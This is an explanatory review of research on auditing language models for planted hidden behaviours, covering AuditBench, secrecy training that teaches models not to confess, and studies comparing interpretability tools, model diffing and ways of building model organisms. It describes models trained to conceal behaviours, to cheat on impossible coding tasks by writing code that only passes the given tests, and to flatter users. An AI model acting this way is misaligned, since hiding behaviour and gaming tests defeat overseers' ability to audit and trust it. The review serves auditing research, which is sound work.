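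Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour. In the first release of the benchmark, in March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confessions on about 51% of test prompts for the document-trained models and 9% for the transcript-trained ones. They therefore used prompts and prefills to draw out confessions, and trained the models to respond differently. The basic form of this secrecy training used only rewritten replies with the confession removed. The stronger form also used the confessions as examples of what not to write, and cut those rates to about 2% and 1%. The two ways of planting a behaviour and two forms of secrecy training give four models for each behaviour.

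### How the agent investigates

The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under study and change that model's instructions. In one configuration it has nothing else, and in each of the other twelve it has one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting the tools' output, then narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the planted behaviour and counts the run as a success if any guess captures it. Sonnet is instructed to reject vague matches.

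The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on each model, which makes 13 × 56 × 16 = 11,648 investigations.

The black-box tools include prefilling, user sampling and text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of the three also has a scaffolded version, in which the agent gives a hint about what to explore, a second language model writes up to 100 different inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once. The remaining black-box tool provides summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, has already held with the model.

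Three of the five white-box tools, the SAE, the logit lens and the activation oracle, return a report on the model's activations for 50 general prompts. The other two steer the model and show the agent a steered response next to the normal one. One steering vector pushes the model towards honesty, and the other pushes it towards the state it is in when its response is prefilled with the start of a confession.

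### Success rates by tool

The table gives the average success over all 56 models for the configurations whose overall rates appear in the main results.

| Tool added to plain chat | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
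| Petri summaries | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped most on the easiest models to audit, which were document-trained and had only the basic secrecy training. On these models, the auditor succeeded in 40.2% of runs with plain chat and in an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. On transcript-trained models with the basic secrecy training, the tools changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for the document-trained group and 3.8 for the transcript-trained group. Since the four groups are the same size, the average effect over the whole benchmark is roughly zero.

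Honesty steering accounts for much of the white-box tools' low average. The published averages imply that the other four white-box tools found the behaviour in about 51% of runs on the easiest models and about 38% overall, slightly better than chat. But scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest models.

Activation oracles and the prefill-based steering vector were the best white-box tools, each beating plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. If there were no ties, a useless tool would win on 8 or more by chance about 40% of the time. The case for these tools therefore depends on large gains for a few behaviours.

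On the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with stronger secrecy training, average success was 22.2%. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

A tool can lower average success and still help with one type of problem, as the Petri summaries did. With them, the agent had 41 successes in 64 runs at identifying the model that agrees with users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 for chat. Petri holds conversations of up to 15 turns, which suits a habit that emerges slowly. The agent identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 for chat. Petri's standard scenarios are mostly about sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve.

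### An SAE and a bias against regulation

One planted behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with basic secrecy training, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with the SAE tool.

The tool used a public SAE made for the original Llama model, so unlike the SAE in the 2025 game, it was not trained on the invented documents. The tool runs the model on general prompts, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?", and collects the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model removes latents for punctuation, formatting and other generic features, then scores how strongly the remaining latents at each token share a specific theme. The tool discards tokens that score below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and shows the agent the labels of the latents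 that are left.

In this case, the labels mentioned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy. It found and reported that the model was biased against regulation of AI in particular. The SAE gave the agent a topic that it had almost never thought of raising, though it did not reveal the behaviour itself.

If the tool made no difference, a gap as large as 1 to 8 would have a probability of about 1.5%. But there are 672 pairings of a tool with a model, and the researchers chose this one as an illustration. Three other tools also did better than the SAE. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

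Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to develop the tool. They developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours, one of which was scepticism about regulation. They chose the 0.4 threshold by trying different values on those 12 models. All 12 had the basic secrecy training, and six of them belong to the group of 14 models on which white-box tools did well, so some of the uplift in that group may come from tuning. Separate averages for the eight behaviours not used in development would show how much.

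No white-box tool helped in the researchers' other example, a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. The agent made the same claim, compared the response with the one for other users, and noticed the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with basic secrecy training.

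### When good evidence does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, a language model saw a tool's collected output and immediately made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output would lead a blinded auditor towards it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three causes.

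Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. An agent given text completion without scaffolding didn't call the tool at all in two thirds of runs. Scaffolded text completion reliably exposes certain behaviours, but the agent without scaffolding found them in only about 15% of runs. With prefilling, the agent often wasted the prefill on an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

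A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent tested the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used the tests to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised by itself. Honesty steering made models produce false confessions, which the agent then pursued. On the easiest models, the summaries lowered success by 5 points and honesty steering by 11.

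The third cause is that recognising a clue is easier than working out what it means. One planted behaviour is to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. For the model with this behaviour, the SAE tool returned latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the answer would see the connection immediately, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. The agent can misread black-box evidence in the same way. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent reported this as flattery.

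The gap is a reason to distrust the second of the tests without an agent. Its judge knows the answer but has to imagine what a blinded auditor would notice, and an unblinded analyst looking through an SAE's latents has much the same problem. The single-guess tests with secret words avoid this because their auditor is blinded. But they give the auditor the tool's output and the type of secret, so they can't detect the first cause.

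### Tools or scaffolding?

The main comparison in AuditBench changes two things at once. Scaffolded tools give the agent up to 100 replies for a single short request, and those replies don't count towards its 25,000-token limit. Three of the white-box tools return the same report every time, regardless of what the agent has learned. An agent that could direct the SAE to a promising topic and receive 100 results might do much better.

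The researchers did not test a scaffolded version of ordinary chat either. If a second model wrote 100 varied questions in the normal chat format, the agent might find many of the behaviours without text completion, user sampling or prefilling. These three tools added nothing without scaffolding, which suggests that the number and variety of inputs matter at least as much as the technique behind each tool. Text completion has an additional advantage on document-trained models, because they learned the behaviour from that kind of text.

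The secrecy training should have favoured white-box tools. It taught models to resist prompts and prefills, which are black-box methods, and did not train them to hide anything from an SAE or an oracle. White-box tools still did no better than black-box ones, which is discouraging for anyone who expected reading activations to be the better way to find concealed behaviour.

A defender of interpretability could answer that secrecy training removes confessions but not the behaviour, so a black-box auditor who asks enough varied questions will eventually see it. White-box tools might matter more for a behaviour that almost never appears in the output. The defender could also say that these five tools are a small sample of what someone could build with access to activations. The results are strong evidence about current tools and the progress made so far, but weaker evidence about white-box auditing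 in general.

### What the success rates leave out

A run counts as a success if one of the agent's ten guesses is right, and wrong guesses aren't penalized. The agent's instructions encourage it to finish close to the ten-guess limit, so a successful report may contain nine wrong guesses, and a developer would have to check all ten.

An agent that gets ten guesses can also succeed by luck. Suppose an agent learned nothing about a model and listed ten common worries about AI systems, each with a 3% chance of matching the planted behaviour. If the chances were independent, it would succeed in 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of runs. The real rate may be much lower because the judge is strict. Researchers could measure it by running the agent on the original Llama model and comparing its guesses with all 14 behaviours. Luck matters less when comparing two tools, because the agent gets ten guesses with each,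 unless one tool leads it to make more varied guesses.

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions include this fact. AuditBench therefore can't measure how often a tool would lead the agent to accuse a normal model. Such false accusations were the blue team's main failure in the sandbagging game. A tool such as honesty steering, which produces false confessions, would probably look even worse on that measure.

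The main results come from one base model and one small investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained models from Qwen 3 14B, but checked only that these showed the behaviours and rarely confessed to them. A more capable investigator might make better use of an SAE's output, but it might also find more behaviours through plain chat, which would reduce the benefit of the tools. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger. The researchers also expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

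The researchers have already revised these results once because of an error in the training data. In the first release, about 11% of the training pairs for the stronger secrecy training contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The affected models sometimes answered a question and then invented the user's next message, which the researchers found in 20.3% of the 11,060 investigations they scanned. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. Success with plain chat fell from about 37% to 35.5%, and scaffolded tools remained the best. The main conclusion didn't change, but the error shows that a model organism can have conspicuous unintended faults.

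### Comparing a model with its original

None of the tools in AuditBench's main comparison uses the original model, although developers normally have one. Model diffing compares a fine-tuned model with the model it was made from. A black-box version compares their answers, and a white-box version compares their activations on the same text. If h₁ is the fine-tuned model's activation and h₀ the original's, then

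d = h₁ − h₀

removes most of what the text contributed and leaves mainly what the fine-tuning changed.

In 2025, Minder and colleagues found that these activation differences can reveal the subject of a model's fine-tuning, even when they are measured on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, turns the differences into words and also uses them to steer the model. An agent given the results identified the subject much more accurately than one that could only prompt the models.

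*Activation Oracles* repeats the experiment with an oracle in place of the lens. The researchers fine-tuned six models on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They asked each model and its original version for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then gave the oracle the difference between their activations and asked only, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" For a model trained on risky financial advice, the oracle's answers pointed to finance, though the prompt had nothing to do with money.

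An agent based on GPT-5 then used the oracle's answers to investigate. A judge graded its conclusion from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required it to notice that something was wrong. The oracle and the lens both averaged about 2, and black-box agents did slightly worse. Most of the models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher grade may have been impossible. The lens needed tuning for each task over about 100 trials, while the oracle needed no tuning.

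The advantage over black-box diffing is uncertain. Kempf and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that simple language-model baselines are "competitive for model diffing".

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* applies two model-diffing methods to AuditBench. One uses singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest components of a matrix. It did substantially better than the previous best methods on document-trained models but hardly better than the baseline on transcript-trained ones. The other, adversarial decoding, contrasts a model's predictions with those of a reference model to bring out words that the model would almost never produce in normal use. It performed about as well as the first method, and it also worked without the original model when the reference was given a safety prompt. Model diffing therefore seems to share the weakness of the scaffolded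 tools, which also gained most of their advantage on document-trained models.

Diffing also depends on the overall difference between the two models being small. AuditBench's models differ from the original by one narrow round of training. A commercial model goes through many rounds that deliberately change thousands of behaviors, and an auditor would have to find the harmful change among the intended ones.

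Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how easily two models learn. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a random fraction p of the adjustable weights. They then compute

R = (behaviour score with fraction p) / (behaviour score with all the weights).

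A model that already has the behaviour should have little to learn before it shows the behaviour everywhere, so its R should be high even when p is small. A model without the behaviour has more to learn. If p is too large, both models learn the behaviour and the difference in R disappears.

The researchers tried this on seven AuditBench behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, each time using 200 examples of a related behaviour instead of the planted one. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. All seven models were distinguishable from the original, most clearly when training could change 10 to 20% of the weights. The researchers had chosen these seven using criteria, fixed in advance, for how clearly each model showed its planted behaviour compared with the original, so the method may do worse on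 models whose behaviour is weaker.

This kind of training doesn't need the prompt that triggers a behaviour, which is often the hardest thing to find. But an auditor has to suspect roughly the right behaviour before collecting the examples, and forming that suspicion is most of the difficulty in AuditBench. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with other tools in a realistic audit, so its benefit to an investigator agent is unknown.

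## Does the result depend on how the behaviour was planted?

In the AuditBench experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, white-box tools helped with some models trained on documents but hardly at all with models trained on transcripts, so the tools may be detecting how the behaviour was planted as well as the behaviour itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on a single subject, whereas an accidental fault would come from a small part of a very large and varied training set. If narrow training leaves traces that a real fault would not, a tool could score well by detecting those traces.

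### Marks left by narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers.

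The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's middle-layer activation h₀ from the fine-tuned model's activation h, then averaged the differences over the samples to get δ.

They used Patchscope to turn δ into words. It inserts δ into a prompt that repeats a series of words, and the model's next word indicates what δ encodes. They also steered each model with δ while it answered ordinary requests. For the model that prefers cats, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into text about a "cozy cat coffee". Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the kind of model, at whichever of the five positions worked best.

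A GPT-5 agent then had to describe what each of the 33 models had learned, without any hint of the subject. With the words, the steered text and five questions to the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. It still did so for 82% when it could ask no questions. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

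Minder and colleagues suspect that the marks are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by favouring cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of h that lies along δ with the matching part of h₀. This is the same kind of swap as in RAVEL, but between two models instead of two prompts. All three models tested became worse at predicting the documents they had trained on. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the mark helped only with the training documents. The third became slightly worse, but by about as much as when the researchers made the same swap along unrelated directions.

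Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no readable trace. It also did not hide the traces of narrow training. When the researchers compared five false-fact models with versions that had never had chat training, δ included the effects of both kinds of training, but the agent did about as well as before. A developer looking for one harmful habit among the effects of ordinary training could not count on a signal this strong.

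### Three behaviours and seven training methods

If the marks come from narrow training, other ways of planting the same behaviour should produce models that are harder to read. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three harmless behaviours. One set of models treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true, a second favours Italian dishes when the subject is food, and a third mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

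The researchers planted each behaviour in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, by seven methods. Three of these are transcript distillation, synthetic document fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They applied each of these three methods to a finished model, once with only the relevant data and once with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in.

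The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to resemble how a behaviour might arise in practice. All of OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could rewrite or add a small number of preference pairs and then repeat the original DPO stage, which uses about 378,000 pairs. To plant a preference for Italian food, they changed about 1.2% of the pairs so that the preferred response featured it. The model then learned this preference along with everything else it learns in that stage.

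Extra versions to test the effects of data order and data source brought the total to 61 models. The researchers also used the models as teachers for 96 students, which are clean models trained on a teacher's answers. Some teachers had only been prompted to show the behaviour.

### Matching how often the behaviour appears

A comparison of training methods can be misleading if some methods plant a stronger behaviour than others. Suppose a model trained with one method mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about war, and a model trained with another does so in 20%. If an activation oracle detects the behaviour more often in the first model, the reason could be the stronger behaviour rather than any marks left by the training method. AuditBench has this problem because it did not match its training methods for how often the behaviour appears.

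Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions of each behaviour appeared at similar rates. They measured the rates on 435 prompts about the relevant subject. In OLMo, the cake models gave false facts in 23 to 31% of answers, compared with 3% for the untrained model; the food models favoured Italian dishes in 9 to 15%, compared with 3%; and the submarine models in the main analysis mentioned submarines in 75 to 81%, compared with 21%. Nearly all versions were within six percentage points of the integrated one, although the document-trained cake models in OLMo were slightly further below it.

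The researchers also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared outside their intended subjects. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, the trained models in the main analysis showed the behaviour in 0.14% of answers on average. Finally, a language model that didn't know the behaviours read ordinary output from each model and tried to guess what was unusual. It often succeeded with OLMo's document-trained submarine models, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

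Models with matched rates can still differ in other ways. A method that plants a behaviour slowly needs more training to reach the same rate, and the extra training could have effects of its own.

### How much the scores changed

To test the activation oracle, the researchers ran each model and its original on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They gave the oracle the differences between the two models' activations and asked it general questions about what the differences contained. A blinded language model then read the answers and guessed the planted behaviour. It guessed correctly in 41.1% of attempts on average for the trained models, but in only 16.3% for the students of trained teachers and 10.8% for integrated DPO models.

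These percentages use the better of two layers for each model. An auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which layer was better, so success in a real audit might be lower.

The logit lens results varied even more. The table covers the five OLMo submarine models in the main analysis. Its last two columns give the average probability that the lens assigns to tokens related to the behaviour when applied to the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. A judge who knew the behaviour decided which tokens counted as related.

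| Training method | Answers mentioning submarines | Relevant tokens, second-last layer | Relevant tokens, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the model trained on unmixed transcripts scores 20 times as high as the integrated model, although it mentions submarines slightly less often. One layer earlier, it has the lowest score of the five models. A researcher who tested the lens at only one layer could therefore conclude that training on unmixed transcripts leads to a high score or a low one, depending on the layer.

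The ranking of the training methods also changes with the behaviour. On cakes, the document-trained models score just over 2% in the last layer, and every other model scores under 0.1%. On Italian food, the document-trained models are close to zero, and DPO with mixed data scores highest, at about 1%. Scores this low are hard to interpret because many of the lens results were no higher than the noise, which Szablewski and colleagues measured by using each judge on models with a different behaviour.

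Changing the base model sometimes changed the order too. The oracle and steering ranked the methods similarly in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but not for cakes. The source of the training data also mattered. The researchers had adapted the submarine data from existing datasets. When they replaced it with data that a language model had written from scratch, the new models were generally harder to read than the original models that showed the behaviour at the same rate.

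Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain these results. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders changed the scores much less than changing the method did. But the tools rarely detected the cake behaviour, so the scores couldn't vary much. The researchers didn't repeat the test with a behaviour that was easier to detect.

SAEs did so badly that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. They used a public SAE for Gemma to find which latents had become more active after training, testing on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. Relevant latents were more common than the noise level in only one of twelve models, and only narrowly. On prompts about military subjects, the SAE picked up the submarine behaviour in all five models tested, but an auditor would have to suspect that subject already to choose those prompts.

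### Why students are harder to read

The students show their behaviours about as often as their teachers, so a weaker behaviour cannot explain most of the fall in oracle accuracy from 41.1% to 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style, which a model trained on it picks up along with the behaviour. A student trains only on its teacher's answers, where the behaviour appears in otherwise normal text.

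The teacher's own training still affected the oracle's success rate, which was 28.9% on students of transcript-trained teachers, 21.7% on students of document-trained teachers and 5.6% on students of DPO-trained teachers. Students of ordinary DPO teachers were about as hard to interpret as integrated DPO models. Making them doesn't require repeating a whole training stage, so they are a way to build difficult tests with less training.

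The researchers trained each student from a different base model than its teacher to avoid subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, as happened with the model that prefers cats. The experiment therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to interpret a student that shared its teacher's base model.

Prasanna and colleagues' auditor, which only read answers, did better on students than on the originals when the instructions pressed the models to reveal their goal, so students are not harder to audit with every method.

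### Does mixing in unrelated data remove the marks?

If the marks come from training on one subject, adding other subjects should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents about false facts. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents made the marks much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the subject.

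In the Lottery models, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons in OLMo, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. On average, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on students of transcript-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points on students of document-trained teachers.

The difference may come partly from what each team held constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed and let the strength of the false beliefs vary. In Llama 3.2 1B, the marks disappeared with the smallest addition of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The false beliefs weakened much less in the other two models, so weaker beliefs can't explain the whole effect.

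Szablewski and colleagues held the behaviour constant instead, which sometimes took much more training. Their OLMo cake model needed 2,688 examples to reach the target rate with unmixed DPO and 13,504 with mixed data. Half of the mixed examples were about cakes, so the mixed model saw about two and a half times as many cake examples as the unmixed one, which could have restored some of the marks that mixing removed.

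The unmixed document-trained cake model in OLMo also saw far fewer examples than in the earlier experiment (960 compared with 40,000), so it may have had a weaker mark to remove. Minder and colleagues found that using fewer documents weakened the marks. Neither result shows that mixing data guarantees a harder or more realistic test.

### Damage to the model

Narrow training can also make a model worse in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, argues for more natural model organisms. According to later work, it showed that many released model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they were trained from.

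*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three requirements for a realistic model organism. The first is that it shows the behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. A model that favours low doses for Asian patients, for example, should not do so for everyone.

The second is that the model keeps its abilities. They measure general knowledge with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, and conversation quality with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers. They divide each score by the original model's and cap the ratio at 1.

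The third is that its output and activations look natural. To test the output, a judge sees worked solutions to school mathematics problems by the planted model and the original, then has to say which of them wrote a new solution. If the judge is right in a share d of cases, the score is

naturalness = 2(1 − d), up to a maximum of 1.

The score is 1 if the judge can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The score for the activations uses Minder and colleagues' method and is 1 minus the share of tokens relevant to the planted behaviour.

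Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 of the models released with *Pando*, whose makers had planted decision rules by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a given response. The models averaged 86% of the original's MT-Bench score. Their naturalness score for written reasoning was 0.47, which means the judge could tell them from the original about 77% of the time. One model, trained to reply only "yes" or "no" to questions about buying a car, gave no reasons when asked for an explanation. Such a model would put an auditor who relied on questioning at a disadvantage, which could exaggerate any advantage of white-box tools.

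Damage can also make white-box tools look worse. Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with DPO, which recovered much of the lost quality, and ran nine tools on the original and retrained versions. The logit lens improved most at helping an agent recover the rule where general knowledge and conversation improved most. Changes in the validation scores accounted for a further 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement.

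A similar pattern held across 19 of the Lottery models. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and on those that held better conversations (correlation 0.61). In one pair of cake models that showed the behaviour equally often, one model answered ordinary questions normally and the other repeated itself. The lens found relevant tokens more often in the model that answered normally. These correlations don't prove that damage to a model makes a behaviour harder to read, because the training method affects both.

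The damage varies a good deal between projects. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their retrained AuditBench models and found that they kept 95.4% of the original's performance at following instructions. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that training on documents and example responses left a model's abilities almost intact but made its preferences less coherent, though the loss of coherence was much smaller than in earlier model organisms. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) compares its new model with the original on general abilities and coherence, and finds the two close on general abilities.

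### Merging back towards the original

To find out how to avoid the damage, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in Llama-3.1-8B that a medical model might pick up from its training data. One makes the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another makes it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third makes it choose low doses for Asian patients.

Their remedy for damage is to average the weights of the planted model with those of the original:

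W = (1 − q) W₀ + q W₁.

Here W₀ is the original model's weights, W₁ is the weights of the model with the planted behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. In one model with the age bias, the behaviour was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the researchers' threshold by q = 0.6. Lowering q also improved the model's medical accuracy and made its written reasoning more natural.

The table gives the average of the five validation scores, including accuracy on ordinary medical questions, for models that showed the bias reliably. A score of 1 means a model is indistinguishable from the original on these measures.

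| Planted bias | SFT | DPO | DPO, then merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 0.921 | 0.958 | 0.970 |
| Low doses for Asian patients | 0.952 | 0.982 | 0.987 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis in women | 0.937 | 0.980 | 0.983 |

Most of the gain comes from replacing SFT with DPO. Merging adds little, and only 58 of 315 merged models still showed the bias reliably enough to count, compared with 34 of 72 DPO models without merging or mixed data. A researcher would have to try several values of q to find a usable one.

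DPO also worked poorly without modification. Wang and colleagues used a version with an extra term that directly rewards the preferred response. Without that term, the age bias appeared in 17% of relevant answers instead of 63%, and 43% of answers were unusable. With aggressive training settings, some models repeated a single token or stopped after a few words.

The researchers advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. In all six comparisons, mixing made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. One chat dataset contained many bulleted lists, and the model trained with it used lists in 11.1% of its solutions, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The medical models trained without chat data had almost no readable marks in their activations, so mixing had little to remove.

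### Whether a realistic model is easier or harder to audit

Wang and colleagues then had an automated auditor investigate 163 of the medical models. They told the auditor that each was a medical model that might be biased, but not what the bias was. They gave it ten of each model's answers, let it question the model further, and in some runs also gave it a white-box tool.

The kind of bias made a large difference to the auditor's success, which was highest for race and lowest for age. A model with the race bias openly relied on the patient's race in the written reasoning for 79% of its biased answers. The rate was 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias. Across all 163 models, the auditor's success without white-box tools rose with how often the model stated the bias (rank correlation 0.79).

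White-box tools improved the auditor's results on race, but honesty steering worsened its results on age. In one run, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor spent all its questions on a suspected link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the patient's age.

The Lottery results for the logit lens don't generalise into a rule that planted behaviours are easier to detect in less damaged models. Under the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers, race-bias models with better medical accuracy produced more relevant tokens, but gender-bias models that were better at conversation produced fewer.

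Readable marks can make a test too easy, damage can make it too hard, and one model can have both. A researcher who knows only that a tool succeeded on 40% of models cannot tell which effect was larger. Comparing two tools on the same models would remove the problem only if the planting method affected both tools equally. The Lottery results suggest that it doesn't, since the integrated model with the Italian preference was among the hardest for the oracle and for steering, but not for the logit lens.

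Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks plant each behaviour in several ways, use more than one base model, and match and report how often the behaviour appears. A tool that found submarines in document-trained, DPO-trained and distilled models would have much stronger support than one tested on 50 models made with a single method. Distilled models would be useful even if they are unrealistically hard. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which put an upper limit on the difficulty of a problem, from models that should resemble the real case.

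The size of these effects in larger models is unknown. Minder and colleagues found marks in models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the Lottery comparison used models with about 1 billion. The behaviours it tested were also harmless, and none required a model to plan or conceal anything. Even integrated DPO changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted at earlier stages to be harder to detect, but have not tested this.

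## Do the tools help predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to predict how it would answer a different prompt. In 2023, Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. By this test, an explanation is good if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered versions of a prompt.

One way to test whether an interpretability tool is useful is to see if its output improves predictions of how a model will respond to a new prompt. To check a prediction, a researcher only has to run the model on that prompt. She doesn't need to know what happens inside the model or plant anything in it, so the test also works on behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

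### Guessing a model's hidden rule

*Pando*, from April 2026, still uses planted behaviour, because a known rule lets researchers see exactly what a tool has missed. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. Each prompt gives ten facts. In one scenario, they describe a car and the model decides whether to buy it. Five facts have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as the price. The other scenarios involve choosing a film and judging whether a request breaks a policy.

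Each tree uses between one and four of the ten facts. For example, a tree that uses only two facts might output yes for a used car under $20,000 or a new car under $60,000, and no for any other car.

The researchers also controlled what a model reveals when asked for its reasons. They trained a third of the models to answer only yes or no, and another third to add a truthful reason, which names facts that the tree uses. They trained the last third to follow the tree but give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no facts with the first. A model in this group might base its answer on whether logging is off but give as its reason whether the user has access to tools.

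To test a tool, the researchers showed GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, ten cases with the fine-tuned model's answers and the tool's output on each case. GPT-5.1 wrote the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new cases. The score is the percentage of new cases on which GPT-4.1's prediction matched the fine-tuned model's answer.

The black-box tool is a prefill of "yes, because" or "no, because". Two of the white-box tools use gradients. If Δ is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", and e is the vector for one token of the prompt, the simpler tool computes

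‖∂Δ/∂e‖,

which is how strongly a small change to that token would affect the decision. It then adds up the results for each fact. RelP, which also did well at finding circuits, uses a modified gradient. Circuit tracing produces a graph of SAE-like units that link the prompt to the answer.

| Information added to the ten cases | Models giving no reasons | Models giving truthful reasons | Models giving false reasons |
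|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, using tree voting instead of GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking for a reason worked best when the reasons were truthful, but was worse than having no tool when they were false. RelP raised accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points, and the simpler gradient raised it by 2.6 to 2.9. The other white-box tools added at most half a point. RelP helped most when there were few cases. With three cases instead of ten, it added about ten points for the models that gave no reasons or false ones.

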